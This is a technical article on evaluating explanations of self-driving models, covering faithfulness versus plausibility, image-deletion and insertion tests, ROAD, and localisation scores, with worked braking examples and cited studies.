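# Evaluating explanations of driving models: human studies and automatic faithfulness tests

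## Driving models, their explanations and what makes an explanation good

A driving model is a learned system that turns camera images and other sensor input into a planned path, or into steering and speed commands. Most are neural networks, and nobody can tell the reason for a particular manoeuvre by reading the numbers inside one. Developers therefore supply explanations, such as a coloured overlay on the camera image, a box around a cyclist or a sentence on a screen. People use these explanations to judge whether a car is safe, so researchers test how good the explanations are, in two ways. Automatic tests compare an explanation with the model's own behaviour, or with labelled objects in the scene, and need no human participants. Human studies show explanations to people and measure what they understand, how much they trust the car and whether they intervene when they should.

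Explanations matter in driving partly because testing cannot cover every situation. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) argues that nobody can list every scenario in which a complex system might fail. If engineers can see why a model braked, they can ask whether the same reason would still apply on a road that no one tested. The weakness of this argument is that it assumes the explanation gives the model's actual reason.

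### Kinds of driving model

The older design uses separate modules in sequence. One detects objects, another predicts where they will move, and a third plans the car's trajectory, which is its sequence of future positions. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, point out that hand-written rules and interfaces cope badly with rare situations, and that perception errors pass from one module to the next. One advantage for explanation is that an engineer can check whether a pedestrian is in the list of detected objects, although this does not show whether the planner used that detection.

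End-to-end models replace the chain with a single network that maps sensor input to a trajectory or control commands. Developers train the network to imitate human drivers or to earn rewards by trial and error. It need not produce any readable list along the way.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in images and text and produces written reasoning and a trajectory. Hu and colleagues write the general form as *a* = *H*(*F*(*x*)), where *x* is the input (images, instructions, the car's speed and recent motion), *F* is a large vision-language model, and *H* is an "action head" that converts the model's internal state into a driving action *a*. In some systems, the language model produces the action itself. In others, which Hu and colleagues call dual-system designs, a slow language model passes guidance to a separate, faster planner.

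Whether a model generates its trajectory from its text matters for explanation. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) describe a model as sampling its reasoning *c* from *p*(*c* | *x*), then its trajectory *a* from *p*(*a* | *c*, *x*). The trajectory can therefore depend on the text, but because it is also conditioned on the input *x*, a network can learn to rely almost entirely on *x* and make little use of *c*. Some models lack even this formal link. Manalu and colleagues note that OmniDrive's planning head does not receive the reasoning at all. Experiments on two VLAs in *CausalDriveBench* (2026) likewise suggested that the models generate language in parallel with the trajectory, and that the language does not feed into it.

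### Four kinds of explanation

A heatmap, or saliency map, is an image overlay that scores each region by its supposed importance to the model's output. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) describes an early example, VisualBackProp, which shows the input pixels that contribute to a network's prediction. Its designers found it useful for debugging.

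In a coarser kind of explanation, the system marks a few objects, such as a red light or a stopped truck, as the supposed reasons for its action. Atakishiyev and colleagues cite the BDD-OIA data set, which pairs four driving actions with 21 explanation templates so that a network can learn to predict an action and its reasons together.

A counterfactual image explains a model's decision by showing an altered scene in which the model would have acted differently, such as the same street without the pedestrian, where the car would have driven on. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) classes such images with causal analysis because they imply that a particular change in the scene would change the output. Testers also deliberately change the input or the stated reasons to see whether the output changes, and such a change is called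 an intervention.

The fourth kind is the rationale, a sentence or passage in which a model states what it will do and why. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018) usefully distinguished rationalisations, which justify behaviour after the fact, from introspective explanations, which draw on the system's internal state. It aimed to produce introspective explanations but judged them by how closely they matched explanations that people had written for videos of human driving. Text can score well on such a measure by resembling what a person would write, whatever happened inside the network.

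### Who uses an explanation, and for what decision

*Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (Hively, 2026) lists sudden stops among the problems for riders of driverless taxis. After a sudden stop, a passenger can stay in the car, ask it to pull over, or decide not to book another, but she has little information to help her choose. *Waymo wants your next robotaxi ride to feel less like a taxi* (Digital Trends, 2026) reports that the voice assistant in Waymo's new cars can pass on a request to pull over but has no access to real-time driving data. Any reason it gave for a stop therefore could not be based on that data.

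A safety driver, the person behind the wheel of a test car, must decide within seconds whether to take over. Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in Automated Driving*, consider a car that explains it is slowing for someone about to cross. The explanation is redundant and adds to the driver's mental load if the driver has already seen the pedestrian, but it is critical to safety if the driver has not. Used this way, the explanation is a hazard warning, which helps as long as the pedestrian exists, even if she played no part in the model's decision.

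Engineers have more time and must decide what to repair and what to test next. They need to know which input caused the output, so a warning about the scene is of little use to them. A crash investigator needs the same information to trace an event back to the component or person responsible. An investigator who accepts a false explanation may blame a part that worked.

### One sentence, two causes

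Suppose that a car is following another vehicle down a city street. A pedestrian steps onto a crossing, the brake lights of the vehicle ahead come on, and the car brakes. The car's screen shows "a pedestrian is crossing". The pedestrian may have caused the braking, or the driving model may have reacted only to the brake lights. A third possible model brakes for either. The three models behave as follows.

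| What the camera shows | Pedestrian is the cause | Brake lights are the cause | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian and brake lights | Brakes | Brakes | Brakes |
| Pedestrian only | Brakes | Drives on | Brakes |
| Brake lights only | Drives on | Brakes | Brakes |
| Neither | Drives on | Drives on | Drives on |

The top row describes the passenger's situation, where all three models brake and the screen shows the same true sentence. She cannot tell the models apart by looking harder, and more rides will not help while pedestrians and braking traffic keep appearing together. An engineer who takes the sentence as the reason for braking will expect the car to brake for a pedestrian on an otherwise empty road, but it will not if the brake lights were the real cause. The model in the last column still brakes when the pedestrian is erased from the original scene, so a tester who tried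 only this edit would wrongly conclude that pedestrians have no effect on it.

In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) found a problem similar to the brake-light example in Alpamayo-1.5, a VLA from NVIDIA. They placed stationary obstacles in the car's lane in a simulator, and 58.1% of the sampled trajectories ran into the space the obstacle occupied. The model's reasoning often named the obstacles, and a simple linear classifier could detect them from its internal representation, so the model had not missed them. On real recordings, the distance the model planned to travel followed the car's own recent speed far more closely than the distance to the object ahead. The shortcut here is speed rather than brake lights, and it leads to too little braking rather than braking for another reason, but the text still named one thing while something else largely governed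 the plan.

Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional built CW-Net, which inserts a layer of named concepts such as "close to cyclist" into a planner and forces the last part of the planner to use them. *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (MIT News, 2026) reports that a test car on a private track consistently stopped for a cyclist, and that the safety driver assumed the planner was responding to the cyclist. In fact, the planner had chosen a trajectory that would have led to a collision, and an emergency braking procedure stopped the car. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) reports that the driver became more cautious around the cyclist after the CW-Net display revealed this.

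Tomov, a Motional engineer who helped lead the research, also writes that if the car brakes, one of the displayed concepts triggered the braking. This is too strong, because in his own cyclist example the braking came from a backup system outside the planner. An explanation may describe the planner accurately and still leave out what caused the car's action.

### Accuracy about the scene and accuracy about the model

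The standard definitions of faithfulness and plausibility come from research on language models. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. Driving needs a third term, grounding, for whether the objects and facts an explanation cites are present in the scene. If a pedestrian is crossing but the model braked because of another car's brake lights, the explanation "a pedestrian is crossing" is grounded and highly plausible but unfaithful. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes the general point that an objectively correct explanation can be unfaithful when the model reached the same conclusion by another route.

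An explanation can also be wrong about the road but right about the planner. Tomov describes a test in which the Motional car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The operator blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. The display showed that the planner was registering a stopped vehicle ahead, where there was none. This explanation was apparently faithful to the planner, and it helped the team resolve the fault. A test that marked explanations down for citing absent objects would have penalised it.

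Reasoning-action consistency is a separate criterion that tests whether the planned trajectory carries out the manoeuvre stated in the rationale. If the screen had read "braking because a pedestrian is crossing", the car would have passed this check because it braked, even if something else had made it brake.

Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation simplifies the computation it describes, so a critic can always find some input on which the two differ. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or range of inputs. This makes sense for the model that brakes for either cause, where "a pedestrian is crossing" names a real cause but omits another. However, nobody can observe the true reasoning process directly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring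 faithfulness as an open problem, with proxies that rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

Comprehension is what someone correctly understands about the model. Researchers often measure it through simulatability, which is how much an explanation improves a person's ability to predict the model's output. Trust is a person's attitude towards the car, whereas reliance is behaviour, meaning whether they leave the car in control or take over. A passenger can distrust the car but still rely on it because they have no way to take over. Calibrated trust rises and falls with how reliable the system is in the situation at hand.

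More trust is therefore not always better. In *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction*, Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues observe that when a machine makes the right decision for the wrong reasons, an explanation that reveals this should lower the user's trust. For example, if a car truthfully explained that it was braking because of the lights ahead, a thoughtful passenger who could see a pedestrian in the road would worry. A questionnaire that counted higher trust as success would probably rate this explanation below an unfaithful one that mentioned the pedestrian.

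### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by who takes part and how realistic the task is. In the most demanding kind, which they call application-grounded, real users do the real job. For example, safety drivers supervise a car on a track while researchers record whether explanations help them take over at the right time. Such studies are slow and expensive, but they directly test whether explanations serve their purpose. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that a fair comparison should include explanations written by humans.

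Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but gives them a simpler task. Participants without special training might choose the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they receive an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and work out what would have to change for the model to produce a different one. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal score as a proxy for explanation quality, without human participants. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once human experiments have validated the kind of model being evaluated, but they also allow it when a method is immature or experiments on people would be unethical.

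A higher level does not include everything below it. Jacovi and Goldberg show why with a thought experiment in which a heatmap over text highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Good performance by real users on a real task is evidence that an explanation is useful, but it does not establish that it is faithful. A study with professional safety drivers could likewise miss the difference between the pedestrian and the brake lights if both appeared in every drive.

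To catch the difference, a test has to cover the middle rows of the table, where the pedestrian is present without the brake lights or the reverse. Removing parts of the image can do that, provided that the tester removes the right parts. Editing the rationale tests a different link, the one from the sentence to the trajectory. Manalu and colleagues discuss an almost identical sentence and find a "double promise" in it: that the stated reason contributes to the manoeuvre, and that the pedestrian is a relevant cause of the slowing. Only the second would hold if a model braked for the pedestrian through its cameras while the text had no influence. Changing the words would then leave the trajectory as it was, although the words had named the true cause. Trust experiments measure the passenger's response to the sentence, and the sentence would be the same whichever cause was at work.

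## Removing parts of the image to test a heatmap

When a heatmap highlights a pedestrian, a tester can alter that part of the image and see whether the car still brakes. NVIDIA engineers tried an early version of this test on PilotNet, a driving model that turned single images from a front-facing camera into steering commands. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) first made heatmaps for PilotNet. The maps highlighted lane markings and the bases of other cars and, on a road without markings, the parked cars along its edge.

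The maps looked right because they highlighted cues that human drivers also use. But the team had built the maps from activity in PilotNet's five convolutional layers, which mainly pick out visual features. The team did not use the three later layers, which mainly turn those features into a steering command. A strong visual feature would therefore have lit up even if it had no effect on the steering.

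Bojarski and colleagues tested whether the highlighted areas mattered by splitting each image into two regions. The highlighted region contained every pixel above a threshold on the heatmap, plus a 30-pixel margin, and the background contained the rest. They shifted only the highlighted region sideways, then only the background, then the whole image. Across 200 images, shifting the highlighted region changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image, and the change grew in proportion to the shift. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect.

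This is good evidence that PilotNet steered mostly by something inside the enlarged regions. It is weaker evidence for the heatmaps, because the margin included pixels the maps had not highlighted, and the team chose the margin's width by trial and error. None of the three conditions used a random region of the same size. Lane markings and cars also moved together, so the test could not separate their effects.

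### Deletion and insertion

A heatmap ranks every pixel, but the PilotNet test used only one cut-off in that ranking. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed two tests for image classifiers, deletion and insertion, that use the whole ranking. They objected to the usual practice of checking heatmaps against boxes people drew around objects. A network may recognise cows by the grass around them, in which case a heatmap that highlights the grass is accurate even though it misses the cow. Comparing heatmaps with where human drivers look has the same weakness.

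A tidy appearance is not a reliable sign that a heatmap is faithful, either. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) reproduced an experiment that replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer. Some heatmap methods still produced coherent, plausible maps after the network had lost everything it had learned.

Deletion works as follows:

1. The tester uses the heatmap to rank the pixels, or small patches of them, from most to least important.
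2. The model processes the intact image, and the tester records its score for the decision in question, such as the probability of braking.
3. The tester covers the top-ranked pixels with a neutral colour, runs the model again, and continues down the ranking until nothing of the image remains.
4. The tester plots the score against the fraction of the image removed and measures the area under the curve.

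If *d*(*k*) is the score after *k* of *n* equal steps, then

deletion area = (1/*n*) × [½*d*(0) + *d*(1) + … + *d*(*n* − 1) + ½*d*(*n*)].

A small area is good because it means the score collapsed soon after the top-ranked pixels were removed. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, give the example of an albatross photo with a deletion area of 0.27. They interpret this to mean that about 27% of the pixels had to be removed before the classifier could no longer recognize the bird at all.

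In the insertion test, the tester instead starts with an empty or heavily blurred image and restores the real pixels, most important first. The formula is the same, except that *i*(*k*), the score after *k* restoration steps, replaces *d*(*k*). A large area is now good because it means a few pixels were enough to bring the decision back.

Petsiuk and colleagues started insertion from a blurred image because a patch of real pixels on a plain background has a hard outline, and a classifier can mistake an oval patch for a balloon. They did not use blur for deletion, since a good classifier can often work out what a small blurred patch contained. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) adds that deletion starts from the real image and so tests the model on inputs near it, whereas insertion starts far away. In its experiments, sharply focused heatmaps did better on deletion and spread-out ones did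 better on insertion. A heatmap method's ranking can therefore depend on how spread out its maps are.

### What to put in the gap

Covering pixels with a constant colour produces images unlike any in the model's training data. A black rectangle covering a pedestrian in the lane may itself make a driving model brake, and the tester would then conclude that the pedestrian had made no difference.

An older remedy called ROAR (remove and retrain) deletes the highlighted pixels from the training images and trains a new model on the results. Because the new model was trained on images with gaps, a fall in its accuracy should mean that the missing pixels held useful information. One drawback is that the tester is examining a different model from the one in the car. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found another in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*: the shape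 of the gap can reveal the correct answer. Suppose a classifier must say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A perfect heatmap highlights the object, the tester deletes it, and the retrained model learns that a gap on the left means "left". Its accuracy stays high, so the perfect heatmap gets a poor score.

Rong and colleagues express this with mutual information, *I*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let *C* be the correct class, *M* the mask that marks the removed pixels, and *x*′ the image after filling. Then

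*I*(*x*′; *C*) = *I*(*C*; *x*′ | *M*) + *I*(*C*; *M*) − *I*(*C*; *M* | *x*′).

The left side determines how accurate a retrained model can be. On the right, *I*(*C*; *x*′ | *M*) is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the tester wants to measure, and *I*(*C*; *M*) is the information in the shape of the gap. The subtracted term can cancel the effect of the shape, but it falls to zero when the gap is easy to spot in the filled image, as it is when the fill is a constant colour. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a network given only the masks reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for one given the full images.

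An alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), fills in the removed pixels so that the gap is hard to see. It sets each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. Where neighbours are missing too, it solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. ROAD then adds a little random noise so that a model cannot detect the averaging, and measures how the model's accuracy falls as more pixels are removed.

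The new fill made results much more consistent. Rong and colleagues ranked eight heatmap methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was about 0 with a constant colour and rose to about 0.6 with the new fill. Retraining also made little difference to the rankings with the new fill, so ROAD leaves it out. Testing one heatmap method took 33 seconds instead of 3,903.

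Averaging neighbours fills in scattered pixels realistically, but over an area the size of a pedestrian it produces a smooth patch of the surrounding colours that doesn't look much like an empty street. ROAD also doesn't fully remove the influence of shape. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes an experiment that blurred finished heatmaps, or replaced each value with the highest value nearby. Both changes improved the ROAD results in most comparisons, even though neither uses the model and so neither can add information about it.

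### A braking scene with two best rankings

Better filling cannot settle every disagreement. Suppose the street from the earlier example, with a pedestrian (P) and the brake lights of the car ahead (L), also has a crosswalk (C). Suppose too that a tester can erase each of these perfectly, and the model gives the following brake scores.

| Visible | Nothing | P | L | C | P+L | P+C | L+C | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
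| Brake score | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

One heatmap ranks the pedestrian first, then the lights, then the crosswalk. Another puts the lights ahead of the pedestrian.

| Ranking | Scores during deletion | Deletion area (lower is better) | Scores during insertion | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, L, C | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.50 |
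| L, P, C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.63 |

The pedestrian-first heatmap has a deletion area of (0.45 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.37, the best of all six possible rankings. The lights-first heatmap has the best insertion area. The six rankings average 0.50 on both tests, so each heatmap is the best possible on one test and no better than an average random guess on the other.

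The two tests rank the objects differently because they start from different scenes. Deletion starts with everything visible. When the brake lights are erased, the pedestrian and crosswalk still produce a score of 0.9, but nothing makes up for the pedestrian, and erasing her cuts the score to 0.5. Insertion starts with an empty road, where adding the pedestrian alone changes nothing and adding the lights alone raises the score to 0.5. Deletion therefore identifies necessary evidence, which the model cannot do without, and insertion identifies sufficient evidence, which is enough by itself. If the car brakes at any score above 0.6, the pedestrian is strictly necessary, since no combination without her scores above 0.5. No single object is sufficient at that threshold, though the lights come closest.

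Shapley values, a popular way of dividing credit, average the effect of adding an object over every possible order. Here they give the pedestrian and the lights 0.33 each and the crosswalk 0.13, so they do not rank the pedestrian above the lights or the reverse. Hama and colleagues show more generally that ranking inputs by Shapley value need not produce the best area when inputs interact.

With only the pedestrian visible, the score is 0.1, so this model would drive on towards someone crossing an otherwise empty road with no crosswalk. An engineer might care most about this score, but neither area reveals it. The insertion test of the pedestrian-first heatmap averages it with the other scores, and testing the lights-first heatmap never produces it. The individual scores are therefore worth publishing alongside the areas.

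### Choosing between tests that disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such conflicts are general. They call two tests rank-non-equivalent if, for some model, input and pair of explanations, the tests put the explanations in opposite orders. By this definition the braking scene is already enough to separate deletion from insertion. Shanklin and colleagues prove the same for three other common tests, in which *s*(*x*) is the model's score for the full input *x*:

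- Comprehensiveness is *s*(*x*) minus the score after removing the features that the explanation marks. Higher is better.
- Sufficiency is *s*(*x*) minus the score when only the marked features remain. Lower is better, despite the name.
- Infidelity is the average of (φ·*I* − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)])², where *I* is a change to the input and φ is the list of importance values. The product φ·*I* is the drop in score that those values predict, so lower is better.

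In the braking scene, an explanation that marks only the pedestrian has a comprehensiveness of 0.4 and a sufficiency of 0.8. One that marks only the lights has a comprehensiveness of 0 and a sufficiency of 0.4. The pedestrian is the better explanation by comprehensiveness, as it is by deletion, and the lights are better by sufficiency, as they are by insertion.

The proof uses one score over four yes-or-no features and compares three explanations of it. One explanation has an infidelity of 0, against 25.5 and 28 for the other two, but it has the worst sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Each of the other two does best on one of those two tests. Adding a feature never lowers the score, so the conflict between the tests does not depend on an erratic model.

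According to Shanklin and colleagues, all such tests share one form, which in simplified notation is

faithfulness = *A*[ℓ(*s*(*x*), *s*(*x*′))].

The designer of a test has to choose the comparisons (which altered inputs *x*′ to compare with *x*), the assessment (what response ℓ counts in the explanation's favour) and the aggregation (how to combine the results, *A*).

Changing the comparisons can reverse a result even when the formula and the model stay the same. Suppose a tester measures infidelity in the braking scene by erasing one object at a time. The score falls by 0.4 for the pedestrian and by nothing for the lights or the crosswalk, so the explanation with zero infidelity gives them importance values of 0.4, 0 and 0. If the tester erases two objects at a time, the score falls by 0.8 for the pedestrian and lights, 0.4 for the pedestrian and crosswalk, and 0.8 for the lights and crosswalk.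 The only values that predict all three drops are 0.2 for the pedestrian, 0.6 for the lights and 0.2 for the crosswalk, so the lights are now the most important object rather than irrelevant.

Tests differ in how they treat a removal that raises the score. Comprehensiveness counts the rise as evidence against the explanation, whereas a test called prediction gap on important features counts the size of the change in either direction. Tests also differ in how they combine results. Most take an average, but some take the correlation between predicted and observed changes. Doubling every importance value would not change that correlation, but it could greatly increase infidelity.

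Shanklin and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the explanations, which can be read in more than one way. A highlighted pedestrian could mean that the car would not have braked without her, or that her presence was enough to make it brake. A test can check only one definite claim, and they suggest three kinds of reasons for choosing it: explanatory reasons, which concern what the explanation is about; institutional reasons, which come from rules about what must be disclosed; and normative reasons, which come from the purpose of the disclosure.

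Their example is the notice that US lenders must send when refusing credit. The notice explains why the lender refused an application it could have approved, so they argue for comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified. They find it harder to decide how to treat factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 to the risk score only when both are present, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally between the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons names the missed payments and the inquiries. It leaves out the short history and the high credit use, although fixing either one would have lowered the score by 4, more than fixing either of the problems it names.

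The same reasoning applies to driving, although Shanklin and colleagues do not discuss it. A passenger who reads on a screen that the car braked for a pedestrian will probably assume that it would otherwise have kept going. Testing that assumption means comparing the original scene with the same street with only the pedestrian erased. An engineer investigating needless stops wants to know whether brake lights alone can trigger braking, which requires an insertion-style comparison. An average over every stage of erasing the scene would not help either of them much.

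Some of the disagreement may be measurement error. Rong and colleagues' results support this, since changing the fill removed much of the conflict between removal orders. Some conflict remained, though, and they suggest that full agreement may not be desirable, because one heatmap method may be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels. The two tests in the braking scene also disagree, although that scene has no gaps or fills. A sensible approach is to fix the fill first, then treat any remaining conflict as a question about what the heatmap is supposed to mean.

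### Steering angles and paths

The formulas so far assume that a higher score means more support for the decision, which isn't true of a steering angle. For example, a model might steer straight ahead, at 0°, between a parked van on its right and an oncoming car on its left. With the van erased, it steers 3° to the right, away from the oncoming car. With the oncoming car erased instead, it steers 3° to the left, and with both erased it steers straight again. If right counts as positive, erasing the van first gives angles of 0, 3 and 0 and an area of 1.5, while erasing the oncoming car first gives an area of −1.5. Under the usual rule that a lower area is better, erasing the oncoming car first would score better only because left is negative.

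Shanklin and colleagues exclude outputs like this from their analysis of signed changes, noting that a tester would have to say which changes count in the explanation's favour. Measuring the size of the change avoids this problem, and the van and the oncoming car then tie, as they should. It also reverses the scoring rule, because a larger area now means the top-ranked object mattered more.

Hama and colleagues keep the direction of the change in output but measure it against a different reference. In regression, where a model predicts a quantity, the output often rises and falls as parts of the input are altered, and it seldom ends near zero. They therefore draw a straight line from the output for the original input to the output for the fully altered one, and measure the area between the curve and that line. They use two rankings of the input's parts, one that should raise the output as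 fast as possible and one that should lower it as fast as possible. For steering, this requires a heatmap that shows which way each region pushes the car. Their tests used house prices and particle physics data, so the method still needs testing on driving models.

A planned path is harder still, because the tester must first reduce the difference between two paths to one number. The average distance between them gives the same score to stopping a metre later and moving a metre towards oncoming traffic. For a question about braking, the change in planned stopping distance would be more informative. If the model samples its trajectories, two runs on the same image can differ, so the tester needs to know how much the path varies with no edit before attributing any change to the missing pedestrian.

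Removing pixels also does not test inputs outside the image, such as the car's own recent speed. Cercola and colleagues found that Alpamayo-1.5 uses this speed as a shortcut. The path from such a model might barely change whichever pixels were removed first, and every heatmap would look equally poor. To find the cause, the tester would have to alter the speed reading as well.

### Results from driving

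The easiest way around these problems is to turn driving into classification. Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues did this in *Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), using 500 two-frame clips and three models trained to judge whether the car could accelerate, steer left or steer right. They wanted to compare heatmaps that score individual pixels with heatmaps that score whole objects. Hiding a truck covers far more of the image than hiding a few pixels, so they compared the two kinds only when the hidden area was equal. For each size of hidden area, they used the F1 score to measure how closely a model's decisions matched its decisions on the intact images. They then plotted the F1 score against the share of the image hidden and took the area under the curve up to 60%, the most that hiding every object could cover.

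Object heatmaps did best for all three models, with areas of 30.9, 40.0 and 33.4 (lower is better), against 32.0, 42.2 and 38.6 for each model's best pixel method. The first two margins are small. Zhang and colleagues also point out that their object heatmaps had a natural advantage. They made them by hiding each object and recording how much the decision changed, which is nearly the same procedure as the test. The difference is that objects are hidden one at a time to make the heatmap and in groups during the test. In the braking scene, hiding objects one at a time would give the brake lights an importance of zero.

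In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) used ROAD to test whether pruning, which deletes a network's least useful connections, improves heatmaps for traffic-sign classifiers. These classifiers are part of some driving systems but do not plan any driving. The researchers trained networks on American and German signs, pruned about 10% to 20% of the connections, and compared the results with ordinary training and with adversarial training, which uses deliberately misleading images. On the American signs, accuracy generally fell faster for the pruned networks as the highlighted pixels were removed. Suwal and colleagues concluded that pruning makes explanations more faithful.

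That conclusion is stronger than their evidence supports. ROAD can compare several heatmap methods on one network, but here each curve came from a different network. A pruned network might lose accuracy quickly because its heatmap correctly ranks the pixels it relies on, or because removing any pixels hurts its accuracy. Also testing each network on images with random pixels removed would help to separate these explanations. The results were also mixed. On the German signs, the curves for ordinary and pruned networks overlapped. With a different network design on the American signs, adversarial training gave the steepest early drop for the simplest heatmap method. Suwal and colleagues had also expected pruning to concentrate importance in fewer pixels, but their measure of concentration barely changed in most cases and fell noticeably in a few.

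*Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (Florez-Zela, 2026) addresses the same difficulty, that a score reflects the model as well as the heatmap. Florez-Zela tested heatmaps for YOLOv8s, a widely available object detector, on 300 detected pedestrians from each of two sets of video from moving cars, PIE and JAAD. Because a detector returns boxes instead of one class score, he used the approach of *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020), which measures how similar the detections in the altered image are to the original one. He calculated the response for each pedestrian by multiplying the overlap between the new box and the old one by the detector's confidence. He cropped the image to about three times the width and height of the pedestrian's box and blacked out pixels in 25 steps. His text gives the maximum removed as half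 of the crop, but his list of settings gives it as 0.3.

A deletion curve that starts higher has more room beneath it, so heatmaps for more confident detections can look less faithful. Across individual pedestrians, the correlation between deletion area and starting response was 0.70 in PIE and 0.82 in JAAD. In PIE, the average deletion area was 0.083 for the least confident third of detections and 0.200 for the most confident third. The corresponding averages for JAAD were 0.039 and 0.161. The average starting response in PIE also rose, from 0.338 to 0.742. Dividing each PIE area by its starting response gives about 0.25 and 0.27, which removes most of the apparent difference.

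Florez-Zela found that correcting each result by dividing it by its starting response was unstable when the detector barely recognised the pedestrian in the crop, so he instead compared PIE and JAAD pedestrians with similar starting responses. For starting responses between 0.2 and 0.8, deletion areas were still higher in PIE, by a statistically significant 0.034 to 0.048. Below 0.2 and above 0.8, there was no clear difference. Grouping pedestrians by the detector's confidence in the full image would not have been enough, because among the least confident detections that confidence had almost no correlation with deletion area, while the response in the crop still correlated strongly with it.

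The remaining gap means that a good result on one set of roads does not guarantee the same result on another, even with the same detector and heatmap method. The gap may arise because pedestrians in the two sets differ in size, lighting or how much of them is hidden, and Florez-Zela's groups were too small to rule these out. A second heatmap method, EigenCAM, showed no significant gap after he corrected for multiple comparisons, although its deletion areas also rose with the starting response. EigenCAM's average area was much worse, at 0.350 against 0.112 for the first method. Part of that difference may reflect the choice of test, since the first method builds its heatmaps by masking parts of the image, much as deletion does.

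Florez-Zela warns against treating any of these gaps as a safety margin. The gaps concern how the detector found a pedestrian, and a planner that receives the detection may still brake for something else.

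## Comparing highlighted objects with labels, human gaze and driving outcomes

Tests that remove parts of an image have to run the model again on every altered copy. Localisation scores take less computation because they compare the heatmap with a reference that people have already supplied, such as a box around a pedestrian or a record of where drivers looked. They are also intuitively appealing, since a heatmap ought to highlight the pedestrian if the car braked for her.

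### The pointing game and overlap

The simplest localisation score is the pointing game, which *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced to compare heatmaps of crowded photographs. The tester finds the highest value in the heatmap. If that point lies inside the labelled box or outline of the object, the heatmap scores a hit, and otherwise a miss. Then

pointing-game score = hits / (hits + misses).

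The score depends on how people drew the labels. In *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, the same heatmaps scored 0.97 against boxes and 0.85 against exact outlines. *OccAM's Laser* (2022) reports a score of 0.90 for a detector that finds road users in laser scans, but notes that the labelled boxes leave out cars' side mirrors. A heatmap that peaked on a mirror would therefore count as a miss.

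Because the pointing game uses only one point, a heatmap can score a hit with most of its highlighting in the wrong place. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes an energy-based version that divides the importance inside the box by the total importance in the heatmap. Another common score is intersection over union (IoU). The tester keeps the part of the heatmap above some cut-off and calculates

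IoU = area inside both the highlighted region and the label / area inside either.

Suppose that a pedestrian's box covers 1,000 pixels and two heatmaps try to explain why a detector found her.

| | Heatmap A | Heatmap B |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted region | 250 pixels, all inside the box | 2,000 pixels, including the whole box |
| Highest value | On her legs | On the car beside her |
| Pointing game | Hit | Miss |
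| IoU | 250 / 1,000 = 0.25 | 1,000 / 2,000 = 0.50 |

Heatmap A wins the pointing game, but heatmap B has twice the IoU. If the detector recognises pedestrians by their legs, A is exactly right, yet IoU penalises it for leaving out parts of the pedestrian that the detector ignored. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) notes for this reason that a good heatmap need not cover the entire object. IoU also depends on the cut-off. If a stricter cut-off shrank B's region to 1,000 pixels, with 300 of them inside the box, its IoU would fall to 300 / 1,700, or 0.18.

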